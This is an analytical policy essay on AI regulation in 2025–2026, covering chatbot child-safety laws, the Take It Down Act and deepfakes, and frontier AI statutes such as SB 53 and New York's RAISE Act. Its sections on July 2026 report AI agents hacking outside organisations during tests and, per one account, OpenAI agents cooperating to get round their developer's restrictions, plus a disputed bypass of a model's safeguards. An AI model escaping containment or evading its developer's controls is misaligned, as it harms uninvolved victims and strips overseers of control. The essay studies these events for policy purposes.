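Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, six weeks after the hearing. It would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify users' ages, and penalise those that let chatbots engage minors in sexual conduct or encourage them to harm themselves. Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* reported in mid-2026 that the bill was waiting for a full Senate vote. The House has passed a milder measure, with disclosures, crisis referrals and break reminders for minors, as part of the KIDS Act. A third proposal,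 the CHATBOT Act, relies on parental controls. EFF objects even to that in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026).

It is still unclear whether state chatbot laws are constitutional, and in August the Joint Commission on Technology and Science thought it too early to say whether companies would challenge them on free-speech grounds. The nearest guide is Garcia's lawsuit, in which a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, declined in May 2025 to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech, and let most of the case go ahead. If other courts agree, states can regulate chatbots much as they regulate products like car seats. If they do not, rules about what a chatbot may discuss will have to pass a test like the one California's law on violent video games failed. Rules on disclosure or incident reports should be easier to defend.

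Lawsuits may set the standard before Congress does, as Axios suggested in *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, using the same lawyers and much of the same text, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). That week Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families in a San Francisco court testing whether the law can hold the company responsible. Dickinson would approve of this route, which is slow but can force companies to hand over the logs that bereaved parents asked for.

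### From a Texas school to the Take It Down Act

The written evidence for the September 2025 Senate hearing also covered deepfakes. In *Testimony of Omny Miranda Martone*, Martone (2025), who runs the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, described being a victim of deepfake pornography. Congress had already legislated on deepfakes by then.

In October 2023 a boy in Aledo, Texas, used an AI app to turn ordinary photographs of 14-year-old Elliston Berry and several friends into nudes, which spread on Snapchat. The same month, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys had made similar pictures of them. In January 2024 fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew more than 45 million views before the company removed it. Berry's pictures stayed online for almost nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted Snapchat.

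In a 2025 survey by Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, about one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 20 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and one in eight said they knew a victim, so these cases were not rare. Thorn has an interest in the issue and relied on what young people reported. But showing that the pictures did harm doesn't require a control group, because making and sharing them without consent is itself the injury.

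Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it without opposition and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. President Trump, whose wife Melania was its most prominent supporter, signed it on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or computer-made. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026, and the FTC enforces it.

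Cruz's bill became law nineteen months after the Aledo pictures, but it still fits the case closely. Snapchat took nine months to remove the pictures and would now have two days. The fit is close partly because legislators had existing laws to copy. Most states already had laws against publishing real intimate pictures without consent, and copyright law had required websites to act on removal requests since 1998.

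### The objections to 48 hours

Hardly anyone defended the pictures, but EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology objected to the removal duty. So did the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse and had long wanted the criminal part. The exceptions for matters of public concern apply to the crime but not to removal requests. Platforms are immune from lawsuits over good-faith removals but risk penalties for removing too little, so a cautious company will delete when in doubt. Copyright law gives the person who posted the material a right to contest its removal, but the Act does not. In 2016 Jennifer Urban and colleagues found that nearly a third of the automated copyright removal requests they studied were questionable. Trump added to the worry in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself too, because, he said, nobody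 was treated worse online.

Supporters reply that the category is narrow, that a request must identify the picture and come from the person shown or someone acting for them, and that a picture can spread too widely to be recalled while a company decides what to do. State court rulings give them some support. The supreme courts of Vermont and Minnesota upheld laws against sharing real intimate images under strict scrutiny, the test that California's games law failed, because they found the harm to victims serious and the laws narrow. But those rulings concerned punishment after a trial, so they offer little guidance on a decision a private company must make in two days. A right of appeal after removal would answer much of the objection without keeping the picture online.

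The first criminal cases have been hard to criticise. In April 2026 a man in Ohio pleaded guilty to offences that included posting fake sexual images, in what the Justice Department called the first conviction under the Act. The removal duty is much newer, and its effects are harder to see. The FTC could test compliance, as it did with game shops, by filing sample removal requests and publishing how long each platform takes.

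### Grok, January 2026

Around the new year, users of X found that they could post a woman's photograph and tell Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress her. Grok often did so publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate counts pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as nudes, but anyone could check the requests and images.

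The Take It Down Act was of limited use. Its removal duty would not take effect for another four months, and its definition covers nudity and sexual acts, so it excluded many of the pictures, which showed women in bikinis. Congress had written the act with a boy using an app in mind, but here the platform owned the tool. The act punishes people who publish images, but not a company whose product makes them on request.

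Governments used the powers they had. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom opened an investigation under Britain's Online Safety Act, and the European Commission and California's attorney general opened their own. British ministers brought into force the offence of creating intimate images without consent, which Parliament had approved in 2025. The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a pending bill to let victims sue. In Kingdon's terms, the scandal opened a policy window for solutions that were already prepared. X first restricted image requests to paying subscribers, then announced technical limits on editing pictures of real people.

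### Direct harm and disputed causes

Sexual deepfakes are easier to legislate against than chatbot deaths because the offence is easy to define and the evidence is clearer. The victim can point to the image, and police can often find the boy who made it or the account that posted it. A death after months of conversation with a chatbot has many possible causes, including illness, family, school and the chatbot itself, and however carefully a law is drafted, the company can dispute each link. Legislators have mostly required chatbot companies to follow procedures, such as a protocol, a reminder or a risk assessment, and a company can do that without making anyone safer.

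The difference also affects how easy the laws are to evaluate. A regulator can time how long a platform takes to remove a picture. To find out whether SB 243 has saved lives, researchers would have to detect a small change among hundreds of teenage suicides a year, in a population where nearly everyone has access to a chatbot. They could more easily compare chatbots' replies to simulated crises before and after the law, if someone keeps running the same tests.

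## Should AI safety advocates use shocking incidents?

Supporters of the chatbot and deepfake laws could point to named victims. Sponsors of the first American laws on frontier AI argued from forecasts and laboratory tests instead, because no frontier model had yet caused a disaster. In July 2026 AI companies disclosed that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. People who want stronger laws now have real incidents to cite, but they disagree about how much to rely on them.

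### Laws that passed on a forecast

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and would have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill picked out models by cost and computing power, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but he agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In a statement published by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a gamble because catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly".

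Newsom and Wiener disagreed about what counts as evidence before anyone has been hurt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Newsom had asked for advice, accepted modelling, simulations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as well as observed harm. Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

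SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The law protects employees who report such dangers.

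The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what Wiener gave up to get the bill passed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, take precautions before training began, and hire independent auditors every year. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a July 2025 draft of SB 53 still required audits, but delayed them until 2030 so that an auditing industry could grow. The final law does not require audits.

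New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a similar history. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it, saying it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). City & State New York (2025) reported that she had first proposed a complete rewrite, which legislative leaders managed to strengthen. The rewritten act takes effect in January 2027.

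| Version | Yearly independent audit | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
| SB 53, September 2025 | No | 15 days | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Yes | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

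The original RAISE Act also banned the release of any model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) records that the rewrite removed this ban, along with a section protecting whistleblowers. The rewrite also created a state office that can write further rules and charge developers for its costs.

In both states, the duty to publish survived, but most of the duties that would have stopped a release or let an outsider check the company did not. SB 53's preamble notes that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. One would expect this result when a law passes without a public outcry, since the companies can object to each clause and few voters are watching. But Illinois passed an audit requirement without an outcry too. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues,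 2026) describes the act, which makes Illinois the first state to require audits. The governor signed it in early July 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's first disclosure, and the audits start in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

### The incidents of July 2026

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that the company had lowered the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also got into four other services, according to MeriTalk (2026).

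Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had attacked real organisations, the earliest in April (Chan 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Anthropic had asked the models to break into another machine and find a hidden piece of information, as an exercise in a fictional setting. The test environment should have been sealed off from the internet. Two of the three organisations told Anthropic that they had not noticed the break-in.

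As in the headset example, more cases turned up once someone looked, but Anthropic also knew how many runs it had searched. It found three incidents in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. With only three cases, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly one in 16,000 to one in 230,000. The figure is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because it covers only tests, and many of the runs may have had no internet access.

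The Anthropic models seem to have pursued their assigned task against the wrong target, which is more a failure of containment than a rebellion. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, gives a more alarming account, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders wants a ban and quoted the most disturbing messages, but agents that cooperate to defeat their developer's controls are a reason for concern whatever the agents' motives.

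### Which responses the incidents caused

The strongest government action of 2026 came before any of this was public.

| Date in 2026 | Response | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | US executive order on voluntary review of new models | Anthropic's April announcement about the hacking ability of its Mythos model |
| 12 June | US order against two Anthropic models | A disputed way round one model's safeguards |
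| Early July | Illinois frontier law | No single incident |
| Late July | Anthropic's review of its test runs | OpenAI's disclosure |
| August | US voluntary framework completed | The June executive order |
| 3 September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act announced | The sponsors cite the summer's incidents |
| October | European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic | The incidents |

HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the June executive order, which lets developers offer the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release and states that it creates no licensing requirement. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because it could not reliably sort its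 users by nationality. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the partner had found a few minor weaknesses that the government already knew about and that were also present in other public models.

The government did not publish the order, so outsiders could not judge who was right (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*, 2026). After two weeks the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos again (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*), and both models returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*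 (2026) argues that companies now treat the voluntary review as compulsory. The centre opposes the administration on most things but concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy, since the finished framework is also unpublished.

The July incidents led to the European inquiry. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for details in October and could open formal investigations in December or January, with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. The Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act had begun on 2 August, on a timetable legislators had set two years earlier. But the act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question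 of whether the act covers such escapes.

In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited the incidents to argue for a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has written rules. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders' office, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Prosecutors could argue that models already on sale meet that test.

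The incidents may also have changed what companies will accept. Six days after the ban bill's announcement, OpenAI published Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, in which its head of global affairs asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI now backed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to endorse. Lehane attributes the change to a jump in AI capabilities, so the hacks are at most part of the reason. But the hacks plainly led to one of his proposals, which would have companies promptly tell outside organisations when a model under test has broken into their systems.

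### Waiting for a warning shot

Researchers on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an incident that alarms governments but stops short of catastrophe. One strategy is to prepare for such an incident in advance. The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic statement of this idea in 1982, writing that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". The discussion of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an essay on AI governance, describes a "wait for a crisis" strategy in which advocates draft legislation, talk to people about it and hold it until Congress is ready. The argument fits the research of Kingdon and Birkland.

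*Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Sputnik as an example of institutions responding more to shocks than to forecasts. Within a year of the Soviet satellite's launch in 1957, Congress passed a large education act, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. According to the essay, a warning shot works by making people see the significance of facts they already knew.

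Sputnik also shows how people can misread a shocking incident. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead in nuclear missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead. The education money may have been well spent, but the United States also built up its arms in response to a Soviet lead that did not exist.

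Sanders takes the July incidents as proof that companies are losing control of their machines, while Luccioni and LaCroix see ordinary corporate negligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the hack "a significant security incident during evaluation", according to Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Each interpretation points to a different law. gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem* identifies communication as the gap to fill, noting that several institutes already draft policy but finding very little work on what researchers should say when a crisis opens a policy window.

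Others think it is a mistake to count on a warning shot at all. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments must build their capacity before the risks are unmistakable, because by then "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". Calvin's worry about speed supports the same conclusion, since the first serious incident might be the catastrophe. The June order against Anthropic also supports preparing early. The government had no agreed standard for when a model is too dangerous, so it used export law, which cut off Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

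The events of 2026 suggest that advocates should prepare for an incident but not wait for one before seeking laws. Three states passed frontier AI laws before the public knew of any hack. The Commission was able to question the companies within three months because a statute was already in place, even if it fits the case badly.

### Joining the child-safety campaign

Child-safety groups can win votes that people warning of AI catastrophe cannot. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Child-safety campaigners and state attorneys general had joined people worried about frontier AI in fighting the ban, which might have blocked SB 53.

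The two movements also want some of the same regulatory tools. SB 1119, one of the four California bills that OpenAI endorsed, would require independent audits of companion chatbots, and another of the four would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. An auditing profession that develops around chatbots could later examine frontier models.

A coalition with child-safety groups has drawbacks, though. Rules on break reminders and crisis lines do not stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen, and legislators who have passed them may feel that they have dealt with AI. Many child-safety groups favour age checks, which alienate civil-liberties organisations that might support incident reporting. Frontier bills would also become tied to the unsettled argument over whether chatbots cause suicides. Advocates can avoid some of these problems by cooperating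 on shared provisions and defending their own bills with their own evidence.

### What false alarms cost

Research on health messages does not support advising AI safety advocates never to frighten the public, as some people do. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers in 2015 and found that frightening messages did on average change people's attitudes and behaviour, more so when the message told them what they could do. But those studies dealt with established dangers such as smoking, and they did not measure what happens when a warning turns out to be wrong.

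Tornado warnings provide some evidence on whether false alarms make later warnings less effective. In a 2009 study, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed more people where forecasters had previously issued more false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. A tornado warning proves right or wrong within the hour, whereas a forecast that AI may cause a catastrophe within ten years can stay unresolved for years.

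AI has had at least one small false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator, GPT-2, citing the risk of malicious use, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still mention the episode when a company calls a new model dangerous. OpenAI could reply that releasing the model cautiously did little harm and that nobody could have known beforehand whether people would misuse it. Advocates would lose less credibility over a mistaken warning if they had said how likely they thought the harm was and what would change their minds.

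### Using other people's tragedies

The ethical objection is strongest when a child has died. Parents who testify about their own loss have chosen to do so, and they usually want a law that would have helped their child. A campaigner who tells the same story to promote a bill on biological weapons is using the death for a different purpose. Publicity also exposes the family. When the Raines sued OpenAI, for example, the company responded by describing their son's earlier troubles.

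Defenders of the tactic correctly reply that their opponents use crises too. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and opponents of regulation used the shock to argue that rules would give China the lead. During the June dispute, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cited the order against Anthropic as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

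That reply justifies speaking up after an incident, because silence leaves others to interpret it, but not using a family's grief without asking or leaving out facts that weaken the case, as Wertham did with his patients. A campaigner can also ask whether the proposed law would have changed what happened. A duty to notify hacked organisations easily passes this test, since two of Anthropic's three victims did not know they had been hacked. A teenager's suicide involving a companion chatbot is not an argument for SB 53, which does not address such chatbots.

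### Bills written in advance

Drafting early gives advocates time to hear objections before a frightened legislature votes, as the sponsors of the 1938 drug law had. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* discusses a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. A critic at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that the state would decide in advance what people may publish. It is better to find out whether he is right while there is time to redraft.

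The weakness of drafting a law in advance is that legislators must guess what will go wrong. The EU's legislators exempted research because they expected the danger to begin when a product reached customers, but the first serious incidents happened in the laboratory. A bill that covers a company's internal use of its models, as SB 53 partly does, is less likely to repeat this mistake.

### Reports that come with a denominator

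Incident reporting could show how often such things happen, but only if the number of test runs or hours of use is also known. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish an anonymous yearly summary from January 2027, but the summary will give only the number of incidents. NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots since 1976, and it warns readers not to treat the totals as rates, because nobody knows what share of near misses people report. Aviation safety analysts calculate rates by dividing accidents by flights or hours flown.

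Counting news stories is a worse way to measure danger. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that classifies AI incidents and hazards from press coverage. One entry, OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026), records a proposed law as a hazard. With entries like this, the monitor will show danger rising whenever politicians talk about it more.

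Legislators could instead require companies to search all their test runs for a specified kind of failure and publish how many runs they searched and how many failures they found, as Anthropic did in July. Companies that search more thoroughly would then report more incidents, so a regulator would also need to know how each company searched.

### Narrow definitions and fixed thresholds

A narrower definition would keep the superintelligence bill from banning things nobody meant to ban. SB 53, California's first frontier AI statute, has the opposite problem because it defines a critical safety incident too narrowly. Its definition mostly requires a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Without such harm, an incident counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.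 Hardly any of the July break-ins seem to qualify, but OpenAI's cooperating agents might. Although the law was in force at the time, it probably did not require Anthropic to report any of its three cases. Lower reporting thresholds would add little burden, because a report does not stop anyone's work.

Thresholds decide in advance who has duties, so governments don't have to improvise as the Commerce Department did in June. A threshold in computing power is easy to check before training starts, but it becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, abilities that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations when SB 53 passed would take about 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> two years later, an eighth of the threshold. New York's original act also covered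 smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs, but the rewrite removed that coverage.

Thresholds based on a model's capabilities avoid Newsom's objection to thresholds based on size, but someone has to measure those capabilities. SB 53 lets each company define its own thresholds, and enforcing them is difficult when the company also interprets them. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI denied it and said its safety framework was ambiguously worded. California officials would not say whether they were investigating.

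### Sunset clauses and reviews

Parliament's renewal of the 1955 comics law is a discouraging precedent for sunset clauses, and research on other laws is only slightly more encouraging. Colorado began putting expiry dates on its regulatory agencies in 1976, and 35 other American states had adopted similar measures by 1981. When the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed these states in 1990, a dozen had repealed or suspended the practice, often because reviews took a lot of time and ended few agencies. Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams studied the sunset clauses in Australia's counter-terrorism laws in 2012 and were disappointed by how little careful review the clauses had produced.

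The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, shows that such a clause does work when legislators learn something new before the deadline. Sixteen of the Act's surveillance provisions had expiry dates, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The government had secretly used one of the other two to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. That provision came up for renewal in 2015, after Edward Snowden had revealed the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

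If an AI law has a sunset clause, legislators need information such as incident rates or audit results well before the law expires. The clause also carries a risk for safety advocates, because opponents can end the law just by blocking its renewal, perhaps in a year when the last incident has faded from memory. SB 53 has no expiry date. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions each year from 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them. The law stays in force, but legislators can ignore the advice.

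### Evaluators who do not work for the company

Every remedy that relies on information depends on who collects it. Anthropic reviewed its test runs with an outside security firm, Irregular, but Anthropic chose the firm and decided what to publish. The audits required by Illinois law go further, but the developer still hires the auditor. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own rules, so a company with weak rules could pass every year.

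The FTC's undercover surveys of game shops are a better example to follow, because the agency ran them itself. A public evaluator could do the same with frontier models, running a fixed set of tests before release and repeating them as models change. It would need access to unreleased systems, staff able to keep up with the companies, and strict security, since the theft of a model would itself be a serious incident. It would also need published standards, so that a company told to hold back a model could see why and appeal to a court, which Anthropic could not easily do in June.

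## How far the past episodes can predict AI law

Advocates who draft AI bills in advance and opponents of those bills are both forecasting from a small number of cases. The advocates expect the next incident to lead to a law, as earlier shocks did, while the opponents expect such laws to fail or do damage, as some earlier laws did.

| Law or code | Trigger | Time from alarm to law | Type of rule | Fate by December 2026 | Known side effects |
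|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug act, 1938 | Poisonous elixir | 8 months | Approval before sale | In use | Unclear |
| Canadian comics ban, 1949 | Delinquency | About 1 year | Crime to publish or sell | Failed to keep comics out; repealed 2018 | Publishers turned to love and sex magazines |
| Comics Code, 1954 | Senate hearings | 6 months | Industry censorship | Last publishers left in 2011 | Horror comics vanished; small firms closed |
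| UK comics act, 1955 | Horror comics | Several years | Crime to publish or sell | Dead letter | None known |
| US drug amendments, 1962 | Thalidomide | Under 1 year | Proof of effectiveness | In use | Some new drugs arrived late |
| UK Video Recordings Act, 1984 | Horror videos | About 2 years | Certificates and censorship | In use, after a 2010 repair | Half the distributors disappeared |
| US games ratings, 1994 | Senate hearing | 7 months | Industry labels | In use | Possibly bloodier games |
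| US Communications Decency Act, 1996 | Online pornography | About 1 year | Ban on indecency | Struck down 1997 | None; Section 230 passed with it |
| US Child Online Protection Act, 1998 | Online pornography | About 3 years | Narrower ban | Blocked; never enforced | None known |
| US children's privacy act, 1998 | Collection of children's data | About 2 years | Parental consent | In use | Children gave false ages |
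| US library filter act, 2000 | Online pornography | About 5 years | Condition on subsidies | Upheld; in use | Filters blocked harmless pages |
| Nine US violent games laws, 2000–2006 | Columbine shootings | 1 to 7 years | Limits on sales or access | All struck down | Over $2 million in legal fees |
| US encryption export limits | None; older than the alarm | Not applicable | Licences for strong codes | Relaxed 2000 | Weak codes exposed websites until 2016 |
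| South Korean night-time games ban, 2011 | Lost sleep, addiction | Several years | Curfew for under-16s | Ended 2022 | *Minecraft* became adults-only |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act, 2016 | Officials' warnings on encryption | Over 20 years | Secret orders to companies | In use; one order under challenge | Apple withdrew a security option |
| US sex-trafficking act (FOSTA), 2018 | Backpage | 15 months | Crime for site owners; less immunity | In force; rarely used by prosecutors | Sites moved abroad |
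| Australian minimum age, 2024 | Teenagers' deaths | Under 1 year | Ban on accounts | In use; under challenge | More parents unaware of use |
| US Take It Down Act, 2025 | Fake nudes of Texas pupils | 19 months | Crime; 48-hour removal | In use | Too early to tell |
| California SB 243, 2025 | Lawsuit over a suicide | 12 months | Safety protocols, disclosure | In force | Too early to tell |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Forecasts and tests | No incident | Published safety plans, reports | In force | Too early to tell |

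Speed does not clearly separate the laws that succeeded from those that failed. Of the four statutes that took about a year or less and are old enough to judge (the two drug laws, Canada's comics ban and the Communications Decency Act), two are still in use. Of the seven that took two years or more, excluding the games laws, four are still in use.

The type of rule seems to matter more. A shopkeeper can read a certificate on a box, and a website can ask for a parent's consent, but a court applying a ban on stories that might corrupt a child has to guess which stories it covers. This pattern is plausible, but anyone who searches twenty cases for a pattern is likely to find one, so it has to be tested on other cases.

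### The cases that are missing

Most of the episodes in the table come from histories of panics, which tend to leave out warnings that proved right. For example, inspectors and doctors raised concerns about asbestos decades before governments acted, and hardly anyone calls that a panic. The table is therefore weak evidence of how often alarms are false.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, checked claims of false alarm in another field. They searched writing on health and the environment and found 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated and later evidence gave high confidence that the danger did not exist. Four cases met both conditions: swine flu in the United States in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of maize. About a third of the cases were real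 risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

Four of the 88 supposed false alarms, under 5 per cent, were both harmless and regulated, but that figure is too low. If every unsettled case turned out to be harmless and regulated, the share would rise to about 38 per cent. The evidence on at least one of them has since shifted in that direction. Hansen and Tickner classed mobile phones as unsettled, and a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link with brain cancer. The European Environment Agency, which published their chapter, also favours precaution. Even so, critics who compile lists of false alarms evidently include many that were not false.

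The table also leaves out alarms that led to no law, though some of these do harm. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. No government banned the vaccine, but many British parents refused it. Because the table lists only statutes, it can't show how likely a scare is to produce one. About one in six of the chatbot bills of 2026 had become state law by the end of July, but that is only a rough guide, since it covers only scares that had already led a legislator to sponsor a bill.

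### How the comparison changes the forecast

Someone in 2026 could estimate the chance that SB 243, California's chatbot law, will last and stay in use by counting how many similar laws survived. With so few cases, the raw proportion can be an implausible zero or 100 per cent. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If *s* of *n* laws survived, the estimate is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

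| Comparison class | Laws | Still in use | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bans: two on internet content, nine on games | 11 | 0 | 8% |
| The same bans, with the games laws counted as one | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Laws protecting children from media in Canada, Britain and South Korea | 4 | 1 | 33% |
| US federal laws of 1996–2000 on children online | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| US drug laws of 1938 and 1962 | 2 | 2 | 75% |

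The forecast ranges from 8 to 75 per cent, and there is no arithmetical reason to prefer one row. Counting the games laws once is probably fairer, because judges rejected them on nearly the same grounds and each ruling made the next more likely, but that choice alone more than doubles the estimate.

The reasons for the defeats are a better guide to AI law than their number. All eleven failed because American courts would not let the government restrict lawful speech on the evidence it had. That objection threatens SB 243's rule on suicide content more than its break reminders, so parts of the same law may have different prospects. Even reporting duties carry some risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and similar content, because the requirement compelled them to speak.

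Those defeats are a poor guide to Britain, where judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. The European Union's highest court, however, can annul EU laws. After the bombings in Madrid and London, a 2006 EU directive required telephone companies to store records of everyone's calls, and the court annulled it in 2014 because it intruded too far into private life. A European rule for scanning messages could face the same objection, but a duty to test a frontier model before release probably would not.

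### A medium or a hazardous product?

The choice between the first and last rows of the forecast depends partly on how closely AI resembles earlier media. A chatbot that talks to a lonely teenager does resemble them, and its effects are hard to isolate for the same reasons. But when an agent breaks into a company's computers, the victim never chose to use it, so advice about parental supervision doesn't help, and investigators can trace what the agent did. A model that helps someone make a weapon also endangers people who have never heard of it.

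Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, published before ChatGPT, recalls clergymen who thought the telegraph was the devil's work and recommends regulating a technology's effects instead of the technology itself. That advice suits a general-purpose tool, but the essay's railway example is wrong. It says governments regulated rates and worker safety and left the equipment alone, yet in 1893 Congress protected American railway workers by requiring automatic couplers and power brakes. The essay also said that research on human-like AI was not advancing as fast as people feared, which now looks wrong.

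Bracanović, in *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, gives a reason to distrust the product comparison. People evolved to be quick to see hidden minds, because overlooking an enemy was more dangerous than imagining one. Bracanović thinks that AI triggers this reflex and that current systems are not agents in any meaningful sense. But the same reasoning supports caution whenever missing a danger would do more harm than a false alarm.

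Neither comparison fits completely, because the same model can comfort a teenager and attack a server. Legislators could treat these uses separately, with speech law limiting how they regulate conversation and safety law governing what the system can do to people outside the conversation.

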